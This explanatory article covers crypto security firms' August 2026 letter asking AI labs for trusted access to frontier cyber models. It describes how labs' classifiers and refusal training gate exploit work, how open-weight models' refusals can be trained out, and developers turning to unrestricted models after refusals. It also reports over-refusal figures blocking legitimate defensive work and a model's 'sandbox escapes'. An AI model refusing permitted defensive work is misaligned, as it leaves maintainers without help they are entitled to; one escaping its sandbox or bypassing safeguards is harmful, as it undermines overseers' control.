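# Crypto firms' 2026 request for access to frontier AI models for cyber defence

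## Crypto software, frontier AI models and the events of August 2026

In August 2026 security chiefs at cryptocurrency companies told the news site Cointelegraph that the people who protect crypto software could not use the artificial intelligence (AI) models best at finding security flaws. Within a week more than 70 organisations had signed an open letter making much the same complaint. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that works on Bitcoin and, more recently, AI, organised the letter. The signatories asked AI laboratories for trusted-access programmes, in which a lab gives vetted users a model that has fewer restrictions or has not yet been released.

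Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. They usually run on their makers' own servers, so the makers decide who may use them and for what. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two American labs at the centre of the complaint, limit security work through safeguards, meaning training, filters and account rules that stop a model from helping with certain requests. Thieves could use the same help. The signatories answered that sophisticated attackers face no such limits, while honest researchers must use weaker tools. This claimed disadvantage is called the defensive gap, and most of the argument about the request is about whether the gap was real and whether it cost anyone money.

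### What there is to protect

A cryptocurrency is digital money without a central bank or a central ledger. Thousands of computers each check the record of transactions, called the blockchain, using node software that rejects new transactions if they break common rules. Bitcoin Core is the main node software for Bitcoin, the oldest and largest cryptocurrency, so a flaw in it can affect everyone who owns bitcoin. Its developers sort bugs into four severity classes. In their *Security Advisories*, they reserve "critical" for bugs that threaten the whole network: theft of coins at the protocol level, creation of coins beyond the fixed schedule, or a permanent split into rival chains. One of their examples is a bug that would let someone inflate the money supply by spending the same coins twice within a single block of transactions.

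Owners deal mostly with a different program, the wallet, which contains no coins despite its name. According to *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from the US securities regulator (the SEC), a wallet stores private keys, the secret codes that give access to the assets. Each private key has a public counterpart, which the SEC, as quoted by the news site HODL FM, likens to an e-mail address because other people can use it to send the owner money but not to spend any. Many wallets also produce a seed phrase, a list of words from which the software can derive the keys again if a device breaks. The wallet makes the phrase from a very large random number, and since anyone who has the phrase controls the money, the owner's safety depends on nobody else being able to guess that number.

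Some wallets run on a phone or computer with an internet connection. A hardware wallet is a small separate device that keeps the keys offline and signs payments itself. Coldcard, a Bitcoin-only hardware wallet from the Canadian company Coinkite, tends to attract careful buyers. Roberts (2026) wrote in *Why the latest Bitcoin hack hurt more than most* that such devices ordinarily give top-notch protection, though the article is about a case in which one did not. *Storing Crypto Assets*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, cautions that hardware wallets can break down or have defects and that sophisticated hackers can sometimes get past them.

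Other owners would rather not look after keys. They leave their coins with an exchange, where people trade them, or with a custodian, a company that holds them on clients' behalf. The exchange or custodian then has to protect an entire business, including its servers, its staff and the ordinary software they use. Philip Martin, head of security at the American exchange Coinbase, gave an example in *The AI arms race in cybersecurity has started. Most companies aren’t ready* (Martin, 2026). In 2019 attackers spent weeks writing to Coinbase employees from hijacked Cambridge University accounts. They then used two previously unknown flaws in Firefox, a web browser unrelated to crypto, one to break into the browser and the other to run code on the machine underneath. Coinbase caught the attack within hours and no customer lost money.

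Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain that move money automatically when certain conditions are met. Developers have used them to build lending and trading services, known collectively as decentralised finance, or DeFi. A smart contract often holds its users' deposits directly, so an error in its logic can cause it to pay the wrong person.

All this software relies on shared components that most owners never hear of, and a bug in a library can affect every product built on it. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, tracks changes in about a dozen projects: several versions of the software for Lightning, a network for fast Bitcoin payments, as well as a cryptographic library, toolkits for building wallets and a payment processor that merchants can host themselves.

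### Why a flaw costs so much

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do harm. An exploit is a working method or program for using that flaw. Every industry has both, but crypto has fewer remedies when a thief exploits a flaw before defenders fix it.

Most of the software in the Bitcoin network is open source, so its code is public. Users value this because they, or someone they trust, can check that a wallet does what its maker promises. Thieves can also read the code and keep any flaws they find secret.

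Blockchain transfers are also final. Once the network has accepted a transaction, nobody can freeze an account or reverse the payment as a bank can. After the Coldcard thefts, for example, Coinkite appealed to whoever held the stolen coins to return them and supplied an e-mail address, according to CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026).

Repair is also difficult. A website that loses its customers' passwords can make them choose new ones, but "once created, a private key cannot be changed or replaced", in the SEC's words. Coinkite corrected its device's software within days, but Bitcoin Optech warned its readers that the correction could not fix a weak seed phrase the device had already made. Each owner therefore had to create a new wallet and move the money into it before someone stole it.

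There are often only a few people to fix flaws. In Bitcoin, many maintainers, the people responsible for an open-source project's code and releases, are volunteers or live on grants. Much of the search for flaws is equally informal. The July issue of Bitcoin Optech that reported the Coldcard thefts also described two vulnerabilities in Core Lightning, one of the Lightning programs, that could have let an attacker exhaust a computer's memory and crash it. Chandra Pratap had found them during an internship. Another developer was already working on a patch for one of them, although nobody had reported the bug.

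Because the code is public and stolen money cannot be recovered, it matters a great deal who learns of a flaw first. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the vulnerability privately and publishes it only after a fix is available. Bitcoin Core has an e-mail address for such reports. A writer in Bitcoin Magazine called the project's earlier public disclosure of serious flaws inadequate, and blamed it for a dangerous belief among users that Bitcoin Core never had bugs. The project has since adopted a formal disclosure policy, partly to give outside researchers an incentive to look for flaws. Someone who looks for vulnerabilities in order to have them fixed is a defender, or a white hat in older slang, whether or not a company pays them.

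Fortune (2026) reported figures from TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis firm, for the six months before August 2026. TRM counted 207 separate attacks, the most it had recorded in any half-year. Losses totalled about $972 million, less than half of the $2.3 billion stolen in the first half of 2025. More attacks with smaller takings could mean that AI has made attacks cheaper, but other explanations are possible, and one very large theft can swing a half-year's total.

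### How an AI model finds a vulnerability

Long before AI, people were finding vulnerabilities by reading code and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of unusual input until something breaks. Pratap made the discovery by fuzzing the messages that pass between two parts of Core Lightning. Fuzzing is good at finding bugs that crash a program, but less good at finding bugs that make it pay the wrong person while otherwise running normally.

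A language model works more like a human auditor. Its operator gives it code and tells it to look for flaws. The model reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for instance that one function relies on a number that a stranger could have supplied. It then writes a small test that should expose the flaw if the hypothesis is right. If it has a machine to run the test on, it runs the test and uses the result to keep, revise or drop the hypothesis. For each hypothesis that survives, it reports where the flaw is, how much harm it could do and how a maintainer might repair it. An AI system that carries out many such steps without a person directing each one is called an agent.

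Francis Pouliot, founder of the exchange Bull Bitcoin, wrote that a Chinese model found a way to steal money in a project he was auditing. He said the model demonstrated the theft on regtest, a private copy of the Bitcoin system that developers run on their own machines with worthless coins, and then helped write the patch. Bitcoin Magazine quoted his posts in *Chinese AI Beats Restricted OpenAI and Anthropic Cybersecurity Models, Bitcoin Industry Warns*.

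That is a single success, reported by someone arguing a case. The results of the Bitcoin Red Team, a volunteer group that scanned hundreds of Bitcoin projects in August, give a better idea of the usual yield. According to InternetUA's *ШІ знайшов майже 5000 вразливостей у проєктах Bitcoin* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the group's first results, automated scanning produced about 91% of the findings, while people steered the models, corrected them and checked the results. Test code had reproduced about 21% of the problems. Many of the rest may have been real flaws, but nobody had yet reproduced them, so the total number of findings can't be treated as a count of vulnerabilities.

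The best models can nevertheless find bugs that skilled people have missed for years. Martin cited a 27-year-old bug that a recent model had found in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing it carefully. In Martin's view, such models read code the way an experienced auditor does, but with a machine's speed and memory.

Finding vulnerabilities is dual use, because these steps are the same whether the operator wants to fix a flaw or exploit it. A defender and a thief can type the same request, and the test that proves a flaw to a maintainer may already contain much of an exploit. Calle, a pseudonymous developer who helped to lead the Red Team, wrote in a post quoted by Bitcoin Magazine that turning a simple memory error into a working attack once took a highly skilled hacker, but "today, that's a single prompt".

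Several developers used frontier models to reproduce the attack on Coldcard almost as soon as the flaw was known, and Bitcoin Optech told its readers to assume for that reason that thieves were exploiting it. The episode also slightly weakens the complaint that followed, since at least some developers evidently had a frontier model that would reproduce the attack.

A dual-use model can help one side more than the other. Martin argued in May 2026 that security is largely a matter of context, and that defenders usually have more of it, including their private code, their logs and their knowledge of how the system grew. A defender who gives a strong model all of this should win. In DeFi the advantage disappears because attackers can read everything that auditors can, so the outcome depends on the models and the people directing them. The same reasoning applies to open-source software generally,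 and it explains why crypto developers care so much about which model they may use. A bank with a mediocre model still has the advantage of private code, which the maintainer of a wallet with public code lacks.

### Open-weight models and open-source software

A model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models private. Makers of open-weight models publish theirs, so anyone can download and run the models. The open-weight model that Bitcoin developers mentioned most in August 2026 was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

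Open-weight models differ from open-source software, although news reports and many developers often call them "open-source" and Bitcoin Magazine uses the two terms interchangeably. Bitcoin Core is open-source software, written by programmers in code that other programmers can read line by line. An open-weight model consists of numbers that nobody can read in that way, and its maker may well have withheld the data and code used to produce it. A developer who uses such a model to check open-source software can therefore fully inspect only the software.

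For security work, the practical difference between a hosted model and one with public weights is who controls it. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, tighten the filters quickly or close an account. Once the weights are public, the maker can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's computer. The copy keeps any refusals the maker trained into the model, but a determined user can train them out. The user also chooses where the model runs. Bitcoin Magazine pointed out that a Chinese model can run in an American data centre, which eases the worry about sending unfixed vulnerabilities to a server in China.

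The labs' restrictions have been partly effective because large models need expensive hardware to run. Martin expected this barrier to weaken, writing that a system that needed $10 million of equipment at the time might need closer to $100,000 in a year or two, and that open-weight equivalents of the best closed models would follow. Martin thought the labs were right to release such abilities carefully and give defenders a head start. Any head start is temporary, however, and in August the crypto industry complained that many of its defenders had not received one.

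### Chronology of August 2026

Coinkite and Bitcoin Optech date the first of the thefts that began this sequence of events to 29 July, while press accounts date the main sweep to 30 July. Time zones may explain the difference.

- **29–30 July:** A thief who could reconstruct badly generated Coldcard seed phrases emptied 1,196 Bitcoin addresses in 41 minutes, taking about $70.2 million according to The Hacker News (2026), and further thefts followed.
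- **4 August:** Cointelegraph published its interviews with crypto security chiefs, who said that defenders lacked access to the strongest AI models for finding flaws.
- **6 August:** The Bitcoin Red Team released its first figures, 4,962 possible security problems in 390 projects after about 30 hours of scanning.
- **About 9 August:** Rob Hamilton, chief executive of the Bitcoin insurance company AnchorWatch, complained publicly that OpenAI had blocked his security research although he belonged to its trusted-access programme, and announced a return to Chinese models.
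- **10 August:** The Bitcoin Policy Institute published the open letter asking frontier labs to set up trusted-access programmes for qualified defenders of open-source and digital-asset software.

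## What the open letter asked for and how it argued

The Bitcoin Policy Institute published its letter less than two weeks after the first Coldcard thefts, while volunteers were still scanning Bitcoin projects for other flaws. The institute addressed the letter to the companies that make frontier models rather than to Congress or a regulator, so any of those companies was free to ignore it.

### The institute and the signatories

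The Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026) calls itself a nonpartisan research organisation and writes mainly about how governments should treat Bitcoin. On its website, it opposed a proposal to make peer-to-peer blockchain systems subject to licensing by American regulators, and wrote that this would destroy their design "at the root". In May 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026) announced a programme to teach British policymakers and officials about digital assets, supported by a charitable grant from Xapo Bank, a private bank in Gibraltar that has worked with Bitcoin since 2013. The institute therefore has a cause to advance and gets at least some of its money from the industry it writes about.

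The Bitcoin Policy Institute's interest in AI was recent but did not begin with Coldcard. In March its researchers gave 9,072 open-ended scenarios about money to 36 models from six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and recorded which kind of money each response favoured. Bitcoin was favoured in 48.3% of responses and stablecoins (tokens priced to track an ordinary currency) in 33.2%. The institute has also published a report on foreign influence in campaigns against American AI data centres, in which it urged Congress to make advocacy groups disclose money from abroad. Neither project was about software security.

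CryptoSlate counted 43 accounts on the list of signatories at launch, according to WorldPing's *Coinbase, Strategy, and Blockstream back AI access push*, a short brief of CryptoSlate's report. Bitcoin Magazine later reported more than 70 organisations. Late signatures probably explain most of the difference, though accounts and organisations may not match exactly.

Most of the well-known signatories are companies. They include Coinbase, the payments company Block, the mining firm MARA, and Strategy, which is best known for its large bitcoin holdings. Trezor, which makes hardware wallets, also signed, as did Casa and Unchained, which help customers divide control of their keys. Many of these firms build their products on open-source code, so they have a stake in its safety. Blockstream also maintains some of that code. It leads the development of Core Lightning, the program in which Pratap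 found two vulnerabilities.

Chaincode, Brink and OpenSats are closer to the volunteers and grant-holders on whose behalf the institute wrote, because all three support people who work on Bitcoin's open-source software. Bitcoin Magazine counted "open-source development groups" among the signatories, so working developers were represented, but mainly through the organisations that pay them. The only individual signatory the magazine names is Alex Thorn, head of research at the financial firm Galaxy.

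Some developers made similar requests individually. PortlandHODL, a pseudonymous Bitcoin Core contributor who also builds software for AnchorWatch, called on OpenAI and Anthropic to create access programmes for US citizens doing defensive work. That was narrower than the request in the institute's letter, which, as Bitcoin Magazine reported it, concerned "qualified" defenders and did not mention citizenship. A rule limited to US citizens would have excluded much of the staff of Trezor, a Czech company.

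### The requests

Antipov (2026) summarised the signatories' requests in detail in *У хакеров — ИИ последнего поколения, у защитников — модели попроще*, a report for a Russian security news site. The signatories first asked for standing programmes of trusted access for vetted defenders. Such programmes need to be in place before an attack because vetting takes time. A lab has to check who an applicant is and what code the applicant works on, then mark the account so that its filters treat security questions differently. A developer who applies on the morning of a theft will probably not be approved before the theft is over. OpenAI already ran a trusted-access programme, to which Hamilton belonged, so the signatories were partly asking labs to extend and clarify existing arrangements.

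They also wanted early access to the most powerful models. Labs usually test a new model for some time before releasing it, and may let chosen partners use it during that period. A maintainer with that access could scan a project's code, check the model's findings, write fixes and publish a new version before the model's public release. Users would then have to install the new version, which can take longer than all the earlier steps combined. If the flaw resembled Coldcard's, they would also have to move their money. A week's notice would do little good in such a case. The signatories argued that even a few months of early access could be enough to find critical errors before similar abilities became widely available and attackers began to use them.

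Antipov lists sufficient computing resources and the ability to run long automated analyses as separate items. Labs generally charge for hosted models by the amount of text read and written. An agent auditing a wallet may read the same files many times, write dozens of tests and run for hours, so one audit can use far more text than an ordinary conversation. Customers willing to pay may still hit hourly or daily limits. By 8 August, the Bitcoin Red Team's campaign had taken more than 100 hours and dozens of contributors to scan 501 projects, with OpenSats covering most of the cost. A maintainer living on a grant could not pay for much of that alone, and would need to repeat the scan whenever the code changed or a better model appeared.

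The letter also asked for a secure environment for working with closed or unpublished code. Even open-source developers have some code to keep secret. During coordinated disclosure, a project's unpublished patch shows where the flaw is. Anyone who pastes it into a hosted model sends it to the lab's servers. The lab may store the exchange, and its staff may read it if a filter flags it as suspicious, which could well happen. A secure environment would presumably mean isolated machines, a promise not to train on the code, and strict limits on what the lab keeps and who can see it. Labs also use stored conversations to detect misuse, so they would have to decide how much monitoring to give up.

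The signatories argued that small non-profit projects and independent developers should qualify as well as large companies and government bodies. For a lab, this may be the most laborious part of the request. It can sign one contract with Coinbase and leave Coinbase to supervise its own employees, but a pseudonymous volunteer who maintains a software library has no employer to vouch for them and may not want to reveal their identity.

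Finally, they asked for direct contact with the labs' security teams. Antipov says the purpose is to report vulnerabilities faster and coordinate repairs better. A lab that tests an unreleased model on public code may well find a flaw in a Bitcoin library, and would need to know whom to tell. A maintainer could also use the contact to ask a person to review work that was blocked by mistake, although neither Antipov nor Bitcoin Magazine mentions that use.

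### The argument and the evidence offered for it

The signatories' reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. **Open-source software protects a great deal of money.** Bitcoin alone holds more than $1 trillion in value, the signatories wrote, and a flaw in a wallet, a cryptographic library or node software can lead directly to losses. The figure covers the whole network. It is a fair measure of what a critical bug in Bitcoin Core might endanger, while a bug in one wallet would endanger only the people who use that wallet. The signatories also placed Bitcoin in a larger class, pointing out that internet services, communications and financial platforms all depend on open-source code.

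2. **AI makes flaws easier to find.** For this the signatories relied on a general description of what current models can do: analyse large amounts of code, look for possible vulnerabilities and help with difficult technical tasks. They accepted that the same abilities speed up attackers. Antipov's summary includes no test results or prices that would show how far the cost has fallen.

3. **Attackers will use AI whether or not anyone allows it.** Hostile states, criminal groups and skilled hackers "will not wait for permission", the signatories wrote. Here they had some testimony. The institute said it had received several independent reports from maintainers of open-source projects, who described sophisticated AI-assisted attacks that already put more strain on small teams than they could easily bear. It mentioned foreign adversaries among the possible sources. An attack did not have to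 succeed to do harm, since developers who spent their days sorting through suspicious activity had less time for new work and routine security checks. In Antipov's account the maintainers and their projects have no names, and there are no dates or technical details. Nor does he explain how the maintainers knew that the attackers were using AI. There may be good reasons for silence, because a project that announces it is struggling invites more attackers, but outsiders cannot check the reports.

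4. **Maintainers are outside the labs' programmes, and safeguards block their work.** "Open-source defenders today occupy the least privileged position in the AI security landscape", according to the letter. The signatories said that the largest labs and their partners sometimes have new abilities months before everyone else, and that Bitcoin Core developers often do not. They added that restrictions on public models can obstruct lawful security analysis. "Sometimes", "often" and "can" leave room for exceptions, and Antipov reports no count of rejected applications or refused requests. The best-known case was Hamilton's, which CryptoSlate joined to the letter in its headline.

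5. **The open-weight models that defenders use instead are weaker.** The signatories said that developers were already using such models to examine wallets, libraries and protocols, for want of anything better. At first sight this contradicts the headline in Bitcoin Magazine, which had Chinese AI beating the American models. The two claims are about different things, however. The headline compares Chinese models with American ones whose safeguards are switched on, and the signatories were comparing them with what the best American models could do for a user whom the safeguards did not stop. A strong model that refuses a task is less use than a weaker one that attempts it.

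The open letter concludes that labs should give qualified defenders early access to their strongest models. The argument assumes that labs can tell defenders from thieves well enough to admit only the defenders. It also assumes that maintainers can fix flaws about as fast as a model finds them, because a head start helps little if the reports pile up unread.

Thorn added a patriotic argument, writing that "Americans should not have to rely on Chinese AI to defend themselves". Antipov and Bitcoin Magazine both summarise the letter's own comparison as one between frontier and open-weight models, with no country named. A strong American open-weight model would have answered Thorn's complaint, but the signatories would still have wanted access to any stronger models the labs kept on their own servers.

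### Early access, fewer safeguards and free compute

News reports tended to use "access" for three different things, and a lab can grant any one of them without the other two. Suppose a volunteer maintains a small library that several wallets use.

Early access would let her use a model before the public can, for example in March instead of June. If the lab left its ordinary safeguards in place, the model might still refuse to write the test that proves a flaw, but she could use it to read her code for three months while few thieves had anything as good. Of the three requests, the signatories' argument about a head start supports only this one. The advantage ends on the day of release, so the lab would have to give her early access again with each new model.

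Fewer safeguards would change how a model responds to requests for help, even if the model had been on sale for a year. That would have resolved most of the complaints that individual developers made in August. Pouliot, for instance, was already paying for American models, but they refused to review a patch he had written with a Chinese one, so neither an earlier release date nor a free subscription would have helped him.

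Antipov and Bitcoin Magazine both say the letter asked for sufficient compute, which a lab could provide for free, at a discount or by letting paying customers use more. If it were free, the lab would cover the cost of running an agent over a project's code, which Coinbase can afford every night but a volunteer may be able to afford only once a year.

The three requests also carry different risks for the lab. Early access lets outsiders use a model that the lab may not have finished testing. Reducing safeguards means a stolen or dishonest account can do more damage. Free compute mostly costs the lab money, so it is the easiest of the three to announce, but if the lab offered nothing else, the volunteer would still get the same refusals.

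Neither Antipov nor Bitcoin Magazine lists looser safeguards as a separate request, which is odd because the signatories complained about safeguards, which they called guardrails, and a trusted-access programme is the usual way to relax them for selected people. The closest item in Bitcoin Magazine's list is early access to "cyber-capable models", but a model can be capable of security work while its filters prevent most of it. WorldPing's brief summarises the demands as trusted access, sufficient compute and secure environments. Trusted access could mean access to an unreleased model, a less restricted one or both. A lab could therefore accept every item on these lists and still block someone in Hamilton's position.

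## How AI labs decide who may use their strongest cyber models

A request to a hosted model must pass two safeguards, and the lab can relax either one for a particular customer. The first is a set of classifiers, smaller AI programs that read requests and answers and stop exchanges that look like attacks. The second is the model's training, which makes it decline some requests that the classifiers allow. A developer sees a refusal in both cases and may not know which safeguard caused it.

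OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures for the effects of both outer filters and refusal training. OpenAI compiled a set of advanced security requests, such as chaining several exploits or getting around a login, and counted how many each model completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading general model at the time, completed 1.5% with every safeguard on and 2.0% for vetted users whose requests skipped the outer filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Nearly all the refusals of these sensitive requests therefore came from training. The test did not cover ordinary code review, where removing the filters may help much more.

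OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example from May of what an earlier model, GPT-5.5, would do for different customers. The user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. For an ordinary customer, the model refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a vetted customer, it built a vulnerable practice server, wrote the exploit and explained how to run it, but declined to try the exploit on a live website. Only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber would do that. A developer who wanted to prove a flaw on regtest, as Pouliot did, would have been asking for roughly what the vetted customer received.

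### Mythos, Fable and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Selected organisations could use it for defence under a scheme named Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and Google, which makes its own frontier models. JPMorganChase was the only bank, and none was a crypto company. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

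The partners were to scan their own systems and open-source code before attackers had anything comparable. The crypto signatories later requested the same head start. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Open-source maintainers, including those who work on Bitcoin, could apply for access from April through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source.

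On 2 June Anthropic added 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, bringing the scheme to only about 200 worldwide. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications among the newcomers' sectors, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also joined.

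A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If a Fable customer's question about security, biology or chemistry triggers the safeguards, the system can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average over all customers, most of whom never ask about exploits, so it is a poor guide to how often a wallet developer would trigger the safeguards.

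Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges more bluntly that, for security professionals, the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". But Anthropic's October help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, says customers can use those models to review code and find vulnerabilities in their own source code, though the classifiers may interrupt exploit validation. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless "cyber work" mostly means later steps such as exploit validation. On that reading, a maintainer could get a list of suspected flaws from a public model but be refused the test that would show which were real.

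Security professionals outside Glasswing can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Under the rules in force in July, set out in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approved applicants faced fewer blocks on dual-use work such as exploiting vulnerabilities. But the programme covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, so when the crypto industry complained in August, approved researchers still could not use it to get access to Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model.

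On 21 August, Anthropic offered a partial way round that. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from people who can give a model instructions directly, because they can try to steer it towards an attack. Someone who receives only a finished product, such as a suggested patch, has much less opportunity to do so. Anthropic therefore let business customers use Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans their code and returns findings with severity ratings and proposed fixes, without letting them prompt the model directly. OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that Anthropic launched in October, follows the same principle (Anthropic, 2026).

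Direct access came on 6 October, when Anthropic reorganised the programme into three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The lowest, Defense Access, is open to individuals, and Anthropic lists open-source maintainers, independent researchers and bug bounty hunters among its intended users. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Specialized Access covers similar tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks, and Anthropic moved Glasswing members into it. A month later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which is now included in all three tiers. It finds vulnerabilities better than its predecessor, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

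### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI mostly took the opposite approach to Anthropic's in April, selling its general models to everyone and relaxing the safeguards for people it had vetted, in a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. On 7 May it introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to be more permissive, so it did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Even so, the model completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's later test, and researchers told the company that they kept running into refusals.

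OpenAI announced its remedy on 10 August, the day the Bitcoin Policy Institute published its letter, but the release had been prepared over weeks and cannot have been a response to it. OpenAI divided trusted access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gave vetted users GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters, and Daybreak Red gave them the specialised cyber models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from frontier models generally, so the crypto developers' complaint was common in security work.

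By December both labs had newer models and different rules for them. The table shows the rules after OpenAI's changes of 10 August and at the start of December.

| Route | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no vetting | GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and earlier general models with standard safeguards |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters, for individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models; standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and usually on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models |
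| OpenAI Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber, for approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber after separate approval; individuals cannot apply |
| Anthropic, no vetting | Fable 5, Opus and Sonnet with cyber safeguards | Newer Fable, Opus and Sonnet models with cyber safeguards |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | One level, with fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet; no Mythos | Three tiers, all with Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5; individuals may apply for Defense Access only |
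| Anthropic Project Glasswing | Mythos 5 for about 200 selected organisations | Members move to Specialized Access |

The two labs moved in opposite directions on access for individuals. Anthropic opened its strongest family of models to vetted individuals. OpenAI said in August that approved individuals could have Red, but at the end of November its help page on the current tiers limited applications to organisations, with only occasional exceptions. An individual with Blue can still use GPT-6.2 Astra, but the model handles their security questions the same way as anyone else's. OpenAI has said it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users.

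### Applying for access

An individual applying to OpenAI must be at least 18, have a paid plan and live in a region where Daybreak is available. The applicant also needs a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in and is much harder to trick than a password. OpenAI specifies in its troubleshooting guide that a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. The applicant can begin the identity check only after setting up the key. Reviewers may also ask what defensive work the person does. OpenAI considers, among other factors, the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a broad criterion that gives reviewers considerable discretion.

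Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government ID, a description of their security work, and sometimes a live selfie. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, according to the current version of its *Cyber Verification Program*. A developer such as Calle or PortlandHODL could presumably keep a pseudonym in public, but Anthropic would have to know their real name.

Higher tiers have stricter requirements. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own testers must show that it has a real security programme, for instance through a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must name the testing team, carry out background checks, and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. No more than 75 people may use the access. Specialized Access is limited to 25 people, and the US government takes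 part in reviewing each organisation. An association of volunteers would struggle to meet these conditions, but most maintainers would not need to, because Defense Access already covers triaging and validating vulnerabilities.

Anthropic says it may reject an organisation if it cannot confirm the organisation's identity or thinks a foreign government could compel the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. None of these reasons excludes crypto as an industry. But verification could be awkward for a project with no legal entity, because applicants must supply a legal name, address and registration number.

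Approval does not always change anything straight away. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so an administrator must enable it for the right people. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must then switch it on for the request. Anthropic's approvals apply to one account, so a developer approved through an employer's account does not have the same access on a personal one. Some refusals that approved users encounter may therefore be due to configuration mistakes, but both companies warn that their safeguards can still stop legitimate work after approval.

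Admitted users accept more monitoring. Anthropic requires most of them to let it retain their data, and its staff may review flagged exchanges. Some organisations are exempt. Anthropic is also preparing to let eligible organisations keep the stored data on cloud systems they control. This would partly provide the secure environment that the open letter requested for unpublished code, at least for larger organisations. A volunteer with an unpublished wallet patch would still have to trust Anthropic with it.

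A user can also lose access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. At OpenAI, a user who turns off the required account security can lose approval and has to repeat the identity check. OpenAI also withdrew Daybreak Blue from some accounts after finding a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and told the account owners to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of success.

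Rejected applicants have few ways to appeal. In July Anthropic admitted that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants, and offered an appeal form. Its current instructions do not mention the form and advise rejected applicants to try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Support staff will review a clearly defensive request that a safeguard has blocked, but this is different from restoring an account. Hamilton's complaint in August, about work that OpenAI blocked after admitting him, fell somewhere between these two cases.

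### What a vetted user still may not do

Trusted access relaxes the rules for dual-use work and leaves other prohibitions in place. When OpenAI described Trusted Access for Cyber in May, it said it would still block the theft of login details, the deployment of malware, techniques for hiding inside a compromised system, and attacks on other people's systems. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier. It also refuses any request with a stated malicious purpose. The looser rules apply only to security work, so an approved researcher who asks about dangerous biology gets the same treatment as any other user.

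The authorisation rule probably matters most for crypto. OpenAI lets users test systems with Daybreak only if they own or operate them or have explicit permission to test them. Wallet makers can easily meet this rule for their own products. It is less clear whether a volunteer may scan hundreds of other people's projects, as the Bitcoin Red Team did, because she runs a copy of public code on her own machine but may never have spoken to the maintainer. Anthropic's rules are clearer on this point because they expressly cover independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure.

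The labs also restrict the sale of work done with these models. A security firm with Anthropic's approval needs a separate approval for each service before using the model on a client's code. In a managed service, the client may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI does not let Daybreak customers extend their access to clients and sends firms that want to do so to a partner programme. DeFi projects commonly hire outside auditors to check smart contracts, and an auditor's ordinary approval would not be enough for that work.

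### Why the labs restrict access

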